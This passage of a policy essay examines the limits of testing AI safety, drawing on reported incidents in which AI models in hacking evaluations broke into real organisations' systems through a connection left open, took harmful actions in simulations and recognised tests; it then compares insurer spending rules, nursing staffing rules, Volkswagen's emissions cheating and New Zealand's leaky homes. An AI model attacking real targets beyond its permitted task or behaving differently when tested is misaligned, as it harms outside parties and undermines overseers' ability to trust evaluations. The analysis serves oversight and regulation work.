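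Even Anthropic's full review missed a fourth break-in, from January. The company found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, in a set of runs with internet access that its first search had overlooked. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude, which found no other case as serious. All seven runs came from evaluations built by a single outside partner, so they provide little evidence of how often models would do the same elsewhere.

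The failure rate also depends on which runs the tester counts. The rate was about one in 23,500 across the original 141,006 runs. The wider search gives a much lower rate, seven runs in 481 million or about one in 69 million, but it included many records that had nothing to do with hacking exercises. If only 1,000 of the original runs took place in environments with an open connection, the rate in those environments was about one in 170. A regulator would need this last kind of figure to judge what a model does when its containment fails.

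### Why more testing runs out

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, a tester would need 3 billion hours without such a failure to support that claim, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The requirement is reasonable, because 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They concluded that no existing method could show that complex software was this reliable, even if it was.

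Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system whose programmers tried to fix each fault that caused a failure. After the 40th failure, the expected time to the next one was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After the 130th, the expected time was 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times that long. Between those two points, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

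This happens because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester needs another long period without failures after each fix. Retraining an AI model changes its behaviour in many ways at once, so by the same reasoning, a clean record for one model is weak evidence about its successor, which may arrive a few months later.

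According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, even though it acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found that their conclusion still held nearly 20 years later. They said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what could be proved, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests affordable. This is partly true of AI agents too. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours each. At 10 hours a run, 1,000 agents in parallel could complete 300,000 runs in about four months. If each agent cost $4 an hour, like Anthropic's automated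 researchers, this would cost about $12 million.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that once tests are easy to run, the doubt becomes whether the simulation is trustworthy and whether the testers can recognise a failure. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, 300,000 apparently clean runs support an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the records of the first three incidents, it flagged two but would probably have missed the most serious.

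### Tests that differ from real use

A bound from testing applies only to the conditions tested. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one setting from tests in another. An AI agent's setting includes its instructions, its tools, and whether its task is possible.

Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misbehaviour as severe as that in the incidents. Anthropic had never tested models in a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. After the incidents, it built simulations of that situation and tested several models over 150 runs. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of its runs. Two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. Anthropic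 warns that these rates are probably too high because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the behaviour. It also says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in practice.

Nonetheless, the results show why random sampling is a poor way to look for this kind of failure. Suppose the dangerous conditions occur in one task in 100,000, and the model does harm in 80 per cent of those tasks. A tester would need about 375,000 randomly sampled tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the problem, but only two runs if they recreated the conditions. However, testers can recreate only conditions they have thought of, and Anthropic thought of these only after the incidents.

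A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but otherwise fails once in 1,000 tasks, it will pass 3,000 tests without a failure about 74 per cent of the time. The tester will then report an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. But only the 300 tests that the model didn't recognise are evidence about real use, and they support a bound of 1 in 100. Adding more tests that the model recognises won't improve that bound.

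Evaluation awareness may have made models look less safe than they are in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, although people usually worry that it makes them look too safe. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had stated that its situation was fake in some way. It was right in the simulation, but models had wrongly reached the same conclusion on the real internet. A tester who knows that a model recognised a test therefore can't simply assume that it would behave worse outside the test.

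Researchers look for evaluation awareness mainly by reading a model's written reasoning. This gives a minimum estimate of how often models recognise tests, because models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. If newer models reveal less in their reasoning, as Astra appears to, a drop in runs that mention testing could mean that a model recognises fewer tests or that it writes about them less often.

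Anthropic has corrected a conclusion that relied too much on written reasoning. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. In September, after more thorough analysis, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims, and attributed the behaviour to recklessness and a biased reading of the evidence, as well as the open connection.

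The July post had also expressed cautious optimism about the newest of the three models, which stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. When researchers reran that model from the same point, it stopped in only about 5.5 per cent of runs.

### Which tests get reported

A developer can get a clean result by repeating a test until no failures appear, just as a team that tries enough useless training methods will find one that appears to work. If a model's true failure rate is 3 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 runs will show no failures about once in 20 attempts. A developer that publishes only that attempt hides about 60 failures in the other 19.

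When safety tests are noisy, developers can more easily choose a model for reasons other than safety. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and omitted some alignment training from the second because it suspected the training made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that omitting the training was a mistake and contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. This admission helps outsiders, who normally see scores only for the version a company releases and don't know what it rejected.

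The developer also decides how to summarise its evidence. METR judged that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's own redacted assessment included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

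Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less information when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. These METR reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it removed nothing. Reviewers in that position can find weak reasoning, but they are unlikely to discover a test that the company left out.

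Medical researchers reduce this problem by registering trials before they begin. An AI developer could give an outside body a list of its planned tests, with the number of runs and the result that would count as a failure for each. It would then report every test on the list and explain any it added later.

### Safety cases and confirmation bias

Tests alone can't show that a disaster is rare enough, so a developer has to fill the gap with an argument, usually a safety case. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases because they invite confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret doubtful evidence favourably. She would rather engineers look for ways the system could cause harm.

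In its July account, Anthropic interpreted its incidents more favorably to its models than it did later. The company attributes this to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. The account was not a safety case, but a developer that wants to release a model on schedule would be under similar pressure, with less reason to go back and check.

One remedy is to have independent reviewers challenge the developer's evidence. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 relied partly on an assessment that found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. METR (2026) reviewed the report and disagreed mainly about how sensitive that assessment was, which determines how reassuring it is to find nothing. Preparing for a review can also uncover problems, as when Anthropic found the fourth break-in while gathering records for METR. METR's investigation of the four incidents is due to last at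 least eight weeks and gives it access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. A developer could go further and pay a second team to write the case against release.

Defenders of safety cases also recommend stating defeaters, the findings that would overturn each claim, before anyone looks at the results. If a developer claims that its test environments have no internet access, any connection from one of them to a public address is a defeater. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and identified the first three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. Someone whose job was to look for that defeater could probably have found them months sooner. The method doesn't help with dangers nobody has thought of, which is a reason to let outsiders add defeaters.

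Arguments that a model lacks a dangerous capability avoid much of the statistical difficulty. A tester who wants to know how often a model would choose to do something harmful may need hundreds of thousands of runs. But a model that has a skill will usually show it in a fair share of attempts when testers ask for it directly, so a few hundred failed attempts can be strong evidence that the model lacks the skill. This assumes that the testers bring out the model's full ability and that the model isn't deliberately underperforming.

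These arguments need precise wording. According to METR's (2026) summary, one of the four general claims in Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment. In 2025, METR had examined a related claim, that the earlier Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR found it unclear which tasks the claim covered, and did not think it applied to simple reasoning about misaligned goals or about whether the model was being tested. It therefore suspected that Anthropic was overconfident about how reliable its monitoring was.

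A capability argument can also fail for every run at once. Reviewers might be 99 per cent sure that a model lacks the skill for an attack, and think that a model with the skill would attempt it in at most 1 run in 1,000. They could then put the chance of an attack in any one run at no more than 1 in 100,000. Over a million runs, their estimates imply a 99 per cent chance of no attacks and a 1 per cent chance of up to 1,000, rather than a steady ten.

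Incident data are harder for a developer to shape, because nobody designs an incident to support a claim. They can also be used to test an explanation. In August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model's internet access in that test was intentional. A connection left open by mistake therefore can't explain that incident, which makes it more likely that the model's own behaviour contributed to the other incidents.

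But an incident can count as evidence only if someone notices it. By the time Anthropic published its July disclosure, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the break-in. A regulator that relied on victims' complaints would have had no incidents on record.

### Claims that outcome evidence can support

Outcome evidence is already good enough for modest claims about behaviour that testers can provoke or count. The run counts in the table apply only if trials are independent and there is a reliable way to recognise failures.

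| Claim | Evidence that could support it now | What would extend it |
|---|---|---|
| The new model does less harm than the old one on a stated kind of task | The same secret test on both models, with all results published | Scenarios that outsiders pick from records of real use |
| It fails less than once in 1,000 tasks of that kind | 3,000 clean runs, each in a different scenario | A limited release with close monitoring |
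| A safeguard stops at least 99 per cent of a known type of attack | 300 staged attacks without a success | New attacks from a team that hasn't seen the earlier ones |
| The model can't carry out a particular attack | Several hundred failed attempts by skilled testers with safeguards off | More time and better tools for the testers, and a repeat for every new model |
| The chance that it causes a catastrophe in a year is below 1 in a million | None from testing alone | Evidence that several separate safeguards would have to fail together |

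A limited release would add evidence from real use, which no simulation fully reproduces. A developer could let an agent handle 30,000 low-risk tasks, check all of them, and expand only if it found no serious failures. The upper bound on the rate of serious failures would then be 1 in 10,000. Several failures could still occur in the next stage, so the developer should be able to detect and repair any harm that a stage could cause.

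Separate safeguards could in principle support much stronger claims. If a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, and 300 clean trials of each put its failure rate below 1 in 100, multiplying the three rates gives a risk below 1 in a million after only 900 trials. But a shared weakness would make that calculation wrong, as it did for the invoice agent and its payment checker. If one mistake has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling all three safeguards, the risk is at least 1 in 1,000. In the July incidents, the connection was open by mistake while the models were deliberately being run without their usual cyber safeguards, so two layers of protection were missing at once. A reviewer should therefore spend more time on what the safeguards have in common than on their individual failure rates, checking for weaknesses such as a shared supplier, a shared network or a monitor that makes the same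 errors as the model it watches.

Where the evidence still falls short, Littlewood and Strigini see only a few honest options. Society can decline to use the system, use it with limited confidence that it is safe enough, or openly accept a weaker requirement, at least at first. They regard accepting a weaker requirement as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by claiming more than their tests can prove.

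## Input rules in health insurance and nursing homes

When tests can't show that a product is safe enough, a regulator can still require its maker to put in a minimum amount of effort. American law similarly requires health insurers to spend a minimum share of their premiums on care. In 2024 the federal government also set a minimum number of nursing hours for nursing homes, but it withdrew the rule the next year. Medical bills and nurses' hours are much easier to define than AI safety research, so problems with these rules would probably be worse in a rule about safety research.

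### The medical loss ratio

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires insurers to spend at least 80 per cent of the premiums they collect from individuals and small employers on medical claims and quality improvement. For large employers the minimum is 85 per cent. Insurers call this share the medical loss ratio because they count claims as losses. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers. The rule doesn't apply to plans in which an employer pays for its workers' care itself. These plans cover about two-thirds of people with insurance through work, according to *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates* (McGough, Ortaliza and Cox, 2026).

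eCFR's *Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio* sets out the calculation. An insurer adds its claims to its spending on quality improvement, then divides the total by its premiums minus taxes and regulatory fees. Suppose it collects $100 million in premiums, pays $5 million in taxes and fees, and spends $74 million on claims and $1 million on quality improvement. Its ratio is 75 divided by 95, or 78.9 per cent. It should have spent $76 million, so it owes its customers about $1 million. If the law didn't let it subtract taxes and fees, it would owe $5 million.

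Insurers calculate the ratio separately for each state and type of customer and average it over three years. They paid $14.4 billion in rebates from 2012 to 2025, and McGough and colleagues expect them to pay about $759 million in 2026. The average rebate in 2025 for a person who bought their own insurance was $233.

Many states had similar rules before 2010, but the rules achieved little. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, count 29 such states. State officials usually compared the minimum with the costs an insurer forecast when it asked to raise premiums, and didn't check what it spent afterwards. Even in states with a minimum of at least 75 per cent for individual insurance, more than 40 per cent of that market was in plans that fell below it in 2010. Under the federal rule, insurers have to pay when their actual spending is too low. Nationally,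 the share of individually insured people in plans below 80 per cent fell from 52 per cent in 2010 to 30 per cent in 2013.

### How a minimum can raise costs

The rule limits an insurer's margin as a share of premiums, but not in dollars. An insurer can therefore keep more money if its claims rise. The table leaves out taxes and quality spending.

| Claims | Highest premiums without a rebate | Left for administration and profit |
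|---|---|---|
| $80 | $100 | $20 |
| $120 | $150 | $30 |

Each extra dollar of claims lets the insurer keep another 25 cents, as long as customers will pay the higher premiums and competitors don't undercut it.

The rule also weakens an insurer's reason to control costs. Suppose an insurer collects $100, pays $80 in claims, spends $12 on administration and keeps $8. By spending another $2 on bargaining with hospitals, it could cut claims to $70. Its profit would double to $16 without the rule, but under the rule it would have to refund $10, and its profit would fall to $6. It might still bargain so that it could charge less and win customers, but it would gain nothing from the savings until it did. The formula makes this worse because it does not count activities designed mainly to control costs as quality improvement (eCFR).

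Cicala and colleagues tested whether claims rose, using insurers' financial reports from 2005 to 2013. They compared companies whose average ratio from 2006 to 2010 was below the new minimum with companies that already met it. If both groups would otherwise have continued on their earlier trends, a sudden change in the gap between them after 2010 is probably due to the rule. The main analysis covers 184 insurers in the individual market.

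The ratios of the low-spending insurers rose by 7.3 percentage points more than expected, close to their average shortfall of about 8 points. Their claims per customer rose by about 7 per cent overall, with the increase growing from 4.8 per cent in the first year to more than 11 per cent by 2013. Premiums showed no clear change over the whole period, although one version of the analysis found a fall in the first year. The effect on claims in the group market was smaller, at 2 per cent, and the estimate was imprecise.

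The 7 per cent figure is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 13 per cent. Other parts of the Affordable Care Act took effect at about the same time, and some could have brought these insurers sicker customers. But even if enrolment had grown by 20 per cent, the new customers would have needed to cost 42 per cent more than the existing ones to explain the increase, which Cicala and colleagues consider unlikely.

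The extra claims may have helped patients. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase had probably lowered customers' out-of-pocket costs. The data don't show how much of the increase paid for better coverage and how much went to hospitals that charged more for the same care. A regulator looking only at the ratio would count both as successes, although the law was meant to bring premiums down.

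A minimum safety share would create a related incentive for AI developers. If 5 per cent of all computing power must go to safety research, a developer can use 19 more units for other work for each unit it adds to safety. A developer that wants to expand quickly would look for the cheapest work that qualifies, whether or not it is useful. Unlike an insurer at its minimum, the developer would still benefit from cutting its other costs.

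A minimum can also become a target for companies that already exceed it. *Health Insurers' Claims and Premiums Under the Affordable Care Act* (Callaghan, Plummer and Wempe, 2020) found that plans above the minimum lowered their ratios towards it, while plans below it raised theirs. Cicala and colleagues' data show little movement by 2013 among insurers above the minimum, so the evidence that a minimum lowers their ratios is mixed. A regulator that set a 5 per cent minimum for AI safety should still monitor whether developers that were already spending 10 per cent cut back.

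### Inflated claims and doubtful expenses

At the end of each year, an insurer has to estimate what it will owe for treatment that hospitals have provided but not yet billed. A high estimate raises the medical loss ratio. Eastman, Eckles and Van Buskirk (2018), in *Accounting Discretion and Regulation*, found that insurers consistently overstated these estimates when accurate ones would have triggered rebates. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Insurers Are Overestimating Costs, Lowering Rebates Owed to Policyholders*, Eastman says about 14 per cent of insurers do this, costing customers hundreds of millions of dollars. Eckles suggests counting only claims that have been paid, or making insurers repay what they gained from past overestimates.

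In the earlier study, Cicala and colleagues argue that insurers can't have reached the minimum just by relabelling administrative costs, because quality spending was only about 1 per cent of premiums and administrative costs fell by much less than claims rose. Insurers could still have inflated their estimates of claims, since the study's measure includes treatment not yet paid for. But an overestimate in one year normally lowers the next year's figure, so overestimates would be a poor explanation for an increase that grew over three years.

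The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that enforces the rule, found that some insurers paid bonuses to doctors and hospitals only when the insurer was about to miss its minimum, regardless of the quality of care. Davenport (2022), in *Questionable Quality Improvement Expenses Drive Proposed Changes to Medical Loss Ratio Reporting*, writes that such payments had inflated some insurers' claims by 30 to 40 per cent. An insurer with $100 of premiums and $60 of claims could avoid a $20 rebate by paying $20 in bonuses, a third of its claims.

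Other insurers counted marketing, lobbying, corporate overhead, entertainment and travel as quality improvement. In 2022, after more than a decade of experience with the formula, CMS changed the rules so that insurers can count only expenses directly related to improving quality (ACA Signups, *NBPP 2023 Part 6*). The final rule also tightened the treatment of bonuses (Federal Register, 2022).

CMS loosened the quality-spending category for a time. CMS's *Medical Loss Ratios* (2019) explains that, from their 2017 reports onwards, insurers could claim 0.8 per cent of premiums as quality spending even if they had spent less. An insurer with $100 million in premiums could claim $800,000 without showing what it had bought. The formula no longer contains this allowance. A regulator of AI developers could give a similar flat credit for safety work that is hard to separate from product work, but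 the credit would reward companies that did no such work.

Payments between related companies are another weak point. Suppose an insurer collects $100 in premiums and its customers' care costs $70 at market prices. If the insurer's parent company also owns the clinics, the insurer can pay them $80 for the same care. This raises its ratio from 70 to 80 per cent, so it owes no rebate, and the parent keeps the extra $10 as the clinics' profit. An auditor can detect this by comparing the price with what the clinics charge other insurers, if there are any. A safety budget in dollars would have the same weakness at a developer whose parent company owns the data centres, because the parent sets the price of using the chips. Measuring chip-hours would avoid this problem, but the developer could still relabel ordinary work as safety.

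### What the audits look for

CMS checks every insurer's form for obvious errors and examines a sample in depth. The in-depth examinations started in 2015. According to CMS's *MLR Examinations*, the examiners check each item on the form against the insurer's documents and data, using procedures that CMS developed with state regulators. CMS lists 28 reports on insurers' forms for 2013 and 14 for 2017, so most insurers do not get a full examination in any one year.

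CMS's examinations do find errors that matter. The *Network Health Plan Final MLR Examination Report* identifies many mistakes that affected rebates, including in how the insurer classified group policies. The *Pacific Source Health Plans Final MLR Examination Report* directs the insurer to make sure that the quality spending it reports doesn't exceed what it actually spent. In the *Tufts Associated HMO Final MLR Examination Report*, corrections lowered several of the company's 2019 ratios. Most of these errors were in record-keeping and classification, and Davenport notes that insurers often lack the records to support their quality spending.

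A published percentage isn't enough for this kind of work. Private insurers that provide cover through Medicare, the federal programme for older people, also have to meet an 85 per cent minimum. They reported detailed figures for 2014 to 2017, then had to report only the percentage and any money they owed until CMS (2022) brought back the detailed reports. A developer that publishes one safety percentage gives outsiders about as much information as those insurers gave during the gap.

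### From self-reported staffing to payroll records

Nursing homes used to report their staffing on a form that covered the two weeks before an annual inspection. Since July 2016, CMS has required them to report the hours each member of their nursing staff works each day through the Payroll-Based Journal, using payroll and other records an auditor can check.

In 2018, when CMS began to use these records in its public ratings, Kaiser Health News compared them with the earlier figures for more than 14,000 homes. The new records showed lower staffing at about seven in ten homes, by an average of 12 per cent. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019), in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations*, found that staffing dropped at weekends and rose around the time of inspections.

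The old figures could therefore mislead even when homes reported them truthfully. If a home provides 4 hours of nursing per resident per day in the two weeks before an inspection and 3.4 hours in the other 50 weeks, it reports 4 hours, but its average for the year is 3.42. Daily records prevent this because they cover the whole year. In 2018, CMS also gave its lowest staffing rating to almost 1,400 homes because they had too many days without a registered nurse or couldn't support their figures.

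### Whether more staff improves care

Nursing homes with more nurses tend to provide better care, but that comparison is unreliable. A well-funded home may have both more nurses and better equipment, while a home with very sick residents may need more nurses and still have more deaths. Laws that force homes to hire nurses provide a better test of whether more nurses improve care.

*Intended and unintended consequences of minimum staffing standards for nursing homes* (Chen and Grabowski, 2015) studied such laws in California and Ohio. Total nursing hours per resident rose by about 5 per cent. Inspectors found fewer severe violations, and some health problems that require intensive nursing became less common. But the rules counted an hour from a nurse aide the same as an hour from a better-qualified nurse, so homes relied more on aides. They also cut staff whose work didn't count towards the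 minimum, as the multitask model of incentives predicts. Matsudaira (2014) found that homes in California hired more staff as the state's law required, but found no clear improvement in the quality of care.

The effect of a staffing minimum thus seems to depend on who the extra staff are and what the home cuts to pay for them. Even so, regulators have more evidence on staffing minimums for nursing homes than for AI safety, where nobody has compared developers before and after a mandatory increase in safety staff.

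### The federal minimum and its repeal

CMS tried to prevent some of this substitution in its May 2024 rule by setting separate minimums for different staff. GIV Healthcare's *CMS Repeals 2024 Nursing Home Staffing Mandate* lists the minimums as 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides. A home with 100 residents would have needed 348 nursing hours a day and could have chosen which nursing staff worked the 48 hours not covered by the separate minimums. It would also have needed a registered nurse on site at all times.

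Industry groups and Republican-led states sued, calling the standards an existential threat to nursing homes, according to Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025). Federal judges in Texas and Iowa struck down the main requirements in April and June 2025. Both held that CMS had exceeded its authority because Congress had already set a lower requirement for registered nurses. In July, Congress barred the government from enforcing the standards until 30 September 2034, according to CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities*. CMS repealed them in December, effective February 2026.

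HHS (2025), the health department that includes CMS, said the repeal would expand access to care in rural and tribal areas. Concern about access is reasonable, because a home that can't find enough nurses might have to turn residents away or close. A minimum headcount for AI safety could face a similar shortage, since few people have experience in alignment research. Developers might raise their headcount by hiring from universities and non-profits, without adding many researchers to the field.

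The older federal rule is back in force. It requires a registered nurse for at least eight consecutive hours a day and a full-time director of nursing, according to AHA's *CMS repeals minimum staffing requirements* (2025). Two parts of the 2024 rule also survived. Homes must still assess what staff and other resources their residents need, which is a form of management-based regulation. Manatt's *Trump Administration Repeals Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* adds that there is still a requirement to report how much money from Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, goes to care staff. The requirements to plan and disclose thus outlasted the numerical minimum, even though CMS had good data for enforcing that minimum.

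### What a safety share would need

Auditors can check these inputs partly because someone outside the company usually has a matching record. A hospital knows what an insurer paid it, and a nurse knows which shifts she worked. No outsider has a matching record of how much computing a developer uses for safety, because a cloud company's bill doesn't show what the chips were used for.

| | Health insurers | Nursing homes | A developer's safety share |
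|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed category | Regulations define claims and quality improvement, with disputes mostly over the second | Job types such as registered nurse and aide | None |
| Records | Medical bills and payments | Payroll and invoices for agency staff | Bills show total computing; the developer's own labels show its purpose |
| Consequence of a low figure | A rebate to customers | A poor public rating, but no penalty under the repealed minimums | None in current law |

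The consequence for spending too little would be the easiest of these to copy. A law could make any developer below the minimum pay the shortfall into a fund for outside safety research, without waiting for a regulator to prove wrongdoing. A developer required to spend $500 million on safety work that spent only $400 million would pay $100 million. It would then save nothing by underspending, and a careful developer with no good projects left could support useful work through the fund.

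Such a payment wouldn't be enough to deter false reporting, since an audit might miss the shortfall. *Do Health Insurers Manage Their Medical Loss Ratios?* (Plummer and Wempe, 2021) notes that insurers face no penalty for missing their minimum beyond the rebates, though they also want to avoid political criticism and reputational damage. A law for AI developers would need a separate, larger penalty for misreporting.

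Defining what counts as safety research is the hardest part. Doctors, hospitals and insurers already agreed on what a medical claim was before 2010, and disputes over quality improvement concerned about 1 per cent of premiums. In safety research, more of the work could be disputed than undisputed. A regulator could start with a narrower input that resembles nursing hours, such as the time qualified staff spend reviewing alerts for every 1,000 that a monitoring system raises. Payroll and alert records could support that figure, and it would rise with the amount of work to be done. It would not cover research into dangers that the monitoring system doesn't detect.

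## Performance standards and safety cases in other industries

Few safety regulators set minimum spending levels like those for insurers and nursing homes. Most require a result, such as low exhaust emissions or a house that stays dry, or ask the operator to show in writing that it controls its hazards. Several of these regimes have failed badly, and official investigators have identified the causes.

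### Volkswagen's emissions software

American law requires car makers to certify that their vehicles meet federal emission limits. Every vehicle sold also needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The evidence for certification came mainly from a laboratory test in which the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. A fixed test treats every maker alike and can be repeated by any laboratory, but makers also know exactly which conditions count.

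From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that detected emissions tests from signals such as steering-wheel position, speed and running time. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and cut them back in normal driving. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard on the road. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, gives a range of 10 to 40 times the standard for nearly half a million vehicles. At the legal limit of 0.07 grams a mile, a car driven 12,000 miles a year would emit about 0.8 kilograms, compared with about 34 kilograms at 40 times the limit.

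Outsiders found the gap by testing the cars on the road. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* notes that the two Volkswagens used different emission-control technologies, so a fault in one device was unlikely to explain the high readings.

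Testing three cars was enough to reveal the problem because the Volkswagens exceeded the emissions limit on ordinary drives, not only in rare conditions. A product that always behaves differently outside the laboratory is easy to expose by measuring it in both places, but no regulator had done so with the Volkswagens for six years.

The road tests didn't show why emissions were high. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars in December 2014, but California's regulators retested them and still found too much pollution. The company admitted to using software to cheat emissions tests only in September 2015, when the EPA was refusing to certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The university researchers who found the high emissions had no power to stop sales.

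The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reports that, a week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told every manufacturer it was adding tests for defeat devices, the legal term for such software. These tests could use any conditions a car might reasonably meet in normal driving, and the agency didn't announce them in advance. In 2017 the European Union began requiring road tests of new models with portable instruments. It first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and it has since tightened that allowance. Makers still know the range of temperatures and speeds that a European road test covers, so they can tune a car to it, though much less precisely than to a fixed sequence on rollers.

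### New Zealand's leaking homes

Unlike the EPA, New Zealand's building inspectors often had no number to compare with a limit. In the 1980s, 19 government departments administered building rules under more than 30 Acts, and councils added their own bylaws. The Building Act 1991, which took full effect in January 1993, replaced these with a national code that specified the results a building had to achieve and let the builder choose the method. An owner could follow an officially approved design or propose an alternative. The council, or a private certifier hired by the owner, then had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that the building would meet the code.

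*Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002), an official inquiry, found that inspectors had definite criteria for applying this test to most parts of the code, but not to damp and durability. The code's objective for outside moisture was to protect people from illness or injury it might cause. An inspector can't tell from that objective whether a particular wall will stay dry. The approved designs also gave little detail on the subject, so councils and certifiers relied on appraisals of cladding products and on statements from the people who did the work, often without further checks.

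Meanwhile, from the mid-1990s, developers built Mediterranean-style homes with flush plaster finishes, balconies and no eaves. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that wind drove rain into cracks and joints, and that many walls had no cavity to let the water out. From 1995 the timber frames were often untreated. Hunn and colleagues saw frames with large sections rotted away within two years of construction. A certifier who approved such a house on completion might have seen nothing wrong. Companies that built large numbers of houses to standard designs generally avoided the problem, so the new freedom seems to have done the most harm where builders used it for complicated, unfamiliar designs.

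Private building certification resembled the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark propose for AI. Certifiers competed for customers, and a government body, the Building Industry Authority, approved them and reviewed their work. But the authority was understaffed, and a certifier's mistakes could stay hidden inside a wall for years, so a careless certifier had little reason to fear losing its approval.

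Evidence of the leaks also spread slowly because owners worried about their homes' value, builders worried about lawsuits, and many settlements were confidential. Vancouver stopped most construction with one type of this cladding in January 1996, and North Carolina in effect banned its undrained form that year. New Zealand's inquiry did not start until 2002. It roughly estimated that repairs to apartments built with such cladding over the past decade would cost 120 to 240 million New Zealand dollars.

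According to Layton, the accounting firm PwC estimated in 2009 that the cost for all types of home was $11.3 billion. This assumed 42,000 failed homes, or about $269,000 each. PwC's estimate is 47 times the top of the earlier range, though the two estimates cover different buildings. PwC's range for the number of failed homes ran from 22,000 to 89,000, so the number was still uncertain by a factor of four 16 years after the code took effect.

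Layton warns against treating $11.3 billion as the net cost of the reform. The figure is in 2008 prices and is half as large in 1991 prices. A fair comparison would also leave out losses that the old rules would not have prevented, and count the savings from cheaper and more inventive building. He even thinks it conceivable that the reform did more good than harm. Most people Hunn and colleagues interviewed wanted to keep the performance-based approach.

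In Scoop's *Building report 'sobering' says Minister*, the minister responsible says the inquiry's investigators had not yet found a leak in any building that complied with the code. But the code required buildings to keep water out, so a house that let in damaging amounts of rain didn't comply, even if it had been certified. A law that simply forbade AI models to cause catastrophes would be as correct as this code, and as hard to apply in advance.

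Some developers closed their companies as soon as a project was finished, which made lawsuits less of a deterrent. Anyone partly at fault could be liable for the whole loss, and councils, which can raise local taxes, were often the only defendants left with money. As in Shavell's model of liability, firms that didn't expect to pay for harm had too little reason to prevent it.

New Zealand responded with more prescriptive rules and closer supervision. The NZ Herald lists a return to treated timber for external framing, cavities behind the new kinds of cladding, licences for builders, and accreditation for the bodies that approve building work. Private organisations could apply for accreditation under the Building Act 2004, but when Layton wrote, all 69 accredited bodies were councils. These changes didn't end the problem. BRANZ (2020), the country's building research organisation, reported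 that several studies had found leaks in houses less than ten years old.

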